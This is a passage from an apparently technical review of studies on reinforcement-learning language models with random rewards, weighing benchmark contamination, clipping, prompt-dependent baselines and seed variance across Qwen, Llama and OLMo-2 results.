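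The second line of evidence for memorisation is weaker. Wu and colleagues compared each model's responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. On MATH-500, the overlap was 0.60 after random rewards and 0.56 after correct ones. On 10-step arithmetic, it was 0.25 after random rewards and 0.19 after correct ones. They read the higher overlap under random rewards as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised answers, but we would also expect higher overlap if random rewards changed the model less.

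Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code. The two explanations overlap, because this habit may depend on recognising the question. Shao and colleagues found that the model keeps its accuracy when the numbers in a benchmark question change, but stops writing code when the question is reworded as a different story.

Contamination cannot explain every gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues saw large gains in OLMo-2 on arithmetic word problems generated from templates, where memorising the exact test questions is unlikely to be the cause. Contamination also does not guarantee a gain, since Qwen2.5-7B reproduced a fifth of MATH-500 and still showed no clear improvement.

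### Gains outside the Qwen family

Chen and colleagues reported gains from random rewards in two models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. One was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. With clipping on, its improvement on MATH-500 was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one run without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 when the gradients became too large. The other model, QwQ-32B, is a larger reasoning model from Qwen's developers. It improved on past AIME questions early in training.

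Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains with random rewards, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on the DeepScaleR questions, but its performance fluctuated without much progress over 20 passes through the harder AIME questions. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that random rewards help models that are already strong relative to their training questions.

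Their mathematical argument counts the advantage that correct responses lose when a coin replaces the checker. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. Without dividing by the standard deviation, an accurate checker gives the correct responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. With a fair coin, the expected loss relative to this total is

E[loss] = n(G − n)/G

and the variance of the loss is n(G − n)/(4G). In groups of sixteen, the expected loss is 4 when eight responses are correct, 3 when twelve are, and 0.94 when fifteen are. Chen and colleagues take the decline as a reason why stronger models benefit.

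The formula does not support this conclusion. The expected loss equals the whole advantage the checker would have given, so correct responses have an average advantage of zero at every level of accuracy. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with one correct response out of sixteen has the same expected loss, 0.94, as a model with fifteen. The argument can explain why training curves are smoother at high accuracy, since the variance is smaller there, but not why accuracy would rise. Strong models have been observed to gain more, but only in a handful of models, and no cause has been tested yet.

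Chen and colleagues also argue that their results rule out contamination as the explanation. This claim is too strong. They describe both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B as contaminated on MATH-500, so contamination could still explain a gain in that model. The failure of the 1.5B Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, shows only that contamination is not enough by itself.

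Their case for clean training data has a similar gap. They note that the sources of the DeepScaleR questions, including the AMC and AIME competitions, do not appear in the list of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. But that list includes NuminaMath, which Shao and colleagues cite as the source of their own AMC and AIME questions.

The papers disagree most sharply about clipping. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains with clipping but no gain on average without it. Chen and colleagues used the same model and nominally the same hyperparameters, and found that accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. They say the only deliberate difference was the prompt, because Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. However, the appendix of Shao and colleagues lists that instruction as the default system prompt for Qwen2.5-Math. Only a comparison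 of the code could settle how the two setups differ.

### The score of the untrained model

Chandak and colleagues argue that most of the seven papers they checked understate the model's accuracy before training and so make the gains from training look larger than they were. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured about 64%. The Qwen developers reported 55.4%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with either because it covers the full MATH test set and the prompt included four worked examples.

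Noise cannot explain a gap of almost 15 points on 500 questions. The likely cause is the prompt, as Shao and colleagues show by testing the untrained model with five prompts. The highest score came from a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text. The table shows the gains recalculated from each starting score, assuming the models still score 70.8% after training with random rewards and 78.5% after training with correct ones.

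| Prompt or source of the starting score | Untrained accuracy | Gain, random | Gain, correct | Random gain as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default, used for the main result | 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
| "Math Problem" prompt | 55.8% | 15.0 | 22.7 | 66% |
| Prompt of Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 9.2 | 16.9 | 54% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo prompt | 63.2% | 7.6 | 15.3 | 50% |
| Score measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues | about 64% | about 7 | about 14 | about 46% |
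| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 2.0 | 9.7 | 21% |

On these figures, random rewards raise accuracy little more than a change of prompt does. When Shao and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin its answer with an instruction to solve the problem in Python, its accuracy rose by 15.0 points to 64.4%.

Testing the assumption in the table requires evaluating the trained and untrained weights under the same improved setup. A better setup might raise both models' scores equally, which would leave the original gain intact. Chandak and colleagues cannot rule this out because they compared published scores and did not rerun the trained models. They ask researchers to release trained weights and individual responses.

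Some evidence from Shao and colleagues suggests that a better prompt would raise the trained model's score less than the untrained model's. They trained and tested the model separately with each prompt, and the runs with the Qwen default, "Math Problem" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar accuracy despite starting 14 points apart. If the same is true of the random-reward arm, a better prompt would remove most of that arm's gain from training.

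Both arms share the same starting score, so correct rewards stay 7.7 points ahead of random ones whichever row applies. The baseline dispute therefore weakens the claim that random rewards teach or elicit a great deal, but not the claim that correct rewards do better.

Baseline scores for other models differ even more between studies. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6% on MATH-500 in the study by Shao and colleagues, but only 4.8% in the one by Lv and colleagues. A 67-point gain from 4.8% must include a lot of learning how to present an answer.

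### How often single runs contradict each other

Suppose random-reward training succeeds in a fraction q of runs, and two groups each train one model. The probability that one succeeds and the other fails is 2q(1 − q), which is 50% at q = 0.5 and 18% at q = 0.1. At q = 0.5, four groups with one run each would all get the same result only one time in eight.

For the OLMo-2 checkpoint with four successes in eight runs, the interval for the success rate is 16% to 84%. Across that range, the chance that two independent runs contradict each other is between 27% and 50%. Two groups could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same checkpoint without either making a mistake.

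A related question is how often the control beats the real reward by luck. If the real reward is better by Δ points on average, each arm has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and scores are normally distributed, the control has the higher mean over n runs per arm with probability

P = Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With one run per arm and Δ = σ = 5 points, this is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. The table adds other cases, including the 7.7-point gap reported by Shao and colleagues.

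| Runs per arm | Δ = 5, σ = 5 | Δ = 5, σ = 10 | Δ = 7.7, σ = 5 | Δ = 7.7, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 36% | 14% | 29% |
| 3 | 11% | 27% | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 21% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 1% | 13% | below 0.1% | 4% |

With a 24% error rate, two single-run studies disagree about the winner 36% of the time. None of the four groups reports a standard deviation across seeds for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, so it is unclear which column applies to the original experiment.

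The normal formula can also be too optimistic. For example, if correct rewards always add 20 points, while random rewards add 30 points in half of the runs and nothing in the rest, correct rewards are better by 5 points on average but lose half of all single-run comparisons.

### What seeds could and could not have produced

Chance alone could explain some of the published disagreements, including the rise and fall that Oertell and colleagues saw under GRPO. It could also explain the contrast between MATH-500 and RandomCalculation, if each result comes from one run. If random rewards succeeded in half of runs, they would fail on both the 5-step and the 10-step problems a quarter of the time, even if contamination played no part.

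Chance is a poor explanation for the gain on MATH-500. In Shao and colleagues' sweep of reward probabilities, accuracy rose in all four runs with a nonzero probability. If we treat these runs as repeats of one experiment in which accuracy was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in all four 6% of the time. Adding the replication by Wu and colleagues lowers this to 3%, and the 95% interval for the probability of a rise then starts at 48%. These calculations assume that nobody left out failed runs.

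The contrast between model families is harder to attribute to seeds. If random rewards worked half the time on any model, all six Llama and OLMo-2 models would fail only 1.6% of the time. An exact test of four successes in four Qwen runs against none in six gives p = 0.005, though the runs are not true repeats because they used different models and reward rates. Random rewards could still work on Llama and OLMo-2 models at a lower rate. If one run in four succeeds on such models, all six fail 18% of the time. This would reconcile the flat curves of Shao and colleagues with the large gains that Mao and colleagues found in some OLMo-2 runs.

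The table sorts the disagreements by whether variation between training seeds could produce them without any other cause.

| Disagreement | Could seeds alone produce it? | Other differences | Status of the proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO raises accuracy in one study and moves it both ways in another | Yes | Learning rate, response limit, training questions, batch size | Bias from clipping or normalization: conjecture |
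| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gains in one study but not in another | Yes | Prompt, software | None tested |
| Clipping helps in one study and hurts in another | Possibly, as one group does not say how many runs it made | Prompt, software | Unresolved |
| Random rewards work on MATH-500 but not on new arithmetic | Yes, with one run per reward | Training questions, task, graded reward | Contamination as the cause: plausible, not isolated |
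| Qwen2.5-Math gains and six other models do not | Unlikely, unless successes are merely rarer in the others | Original training data, use of code, starting accuracy | Code habit: partly tested |
| The same untrained model scores 49% or 64% | No | Prompt and other test settings | Prompt effect: demonstrated |
| Qwen completes MATH-500 questions and Llama does not | No | Original training data | Contamination: demonstrated |

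The habit of reasoning in code has the best experimental support among the proposed causes of the difference between model families, but not for random rewards. Across several rewards, 58% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's net gain came from questions on which it switched from prose to code. Forcing other models to start with Python mostly lowered their accuracy, by 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a push towards code could not have helped them.

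Shao and colleagues also ran a direct test, in which a response could earn its reward only if it contained no Python. The gain from format rewards disappeared, but the gain from incorrect labels remained on MATH-500. They report this test for format, incorrect and correct rewards, but not for random ones. Applying the same rule to a random reward would make it depend on the response, because it would penalise code whenever a group contained responses both with and without Python. An experimenter could keep the reward independent of the response by blocking Python during sampling, then check whether the gain remains.
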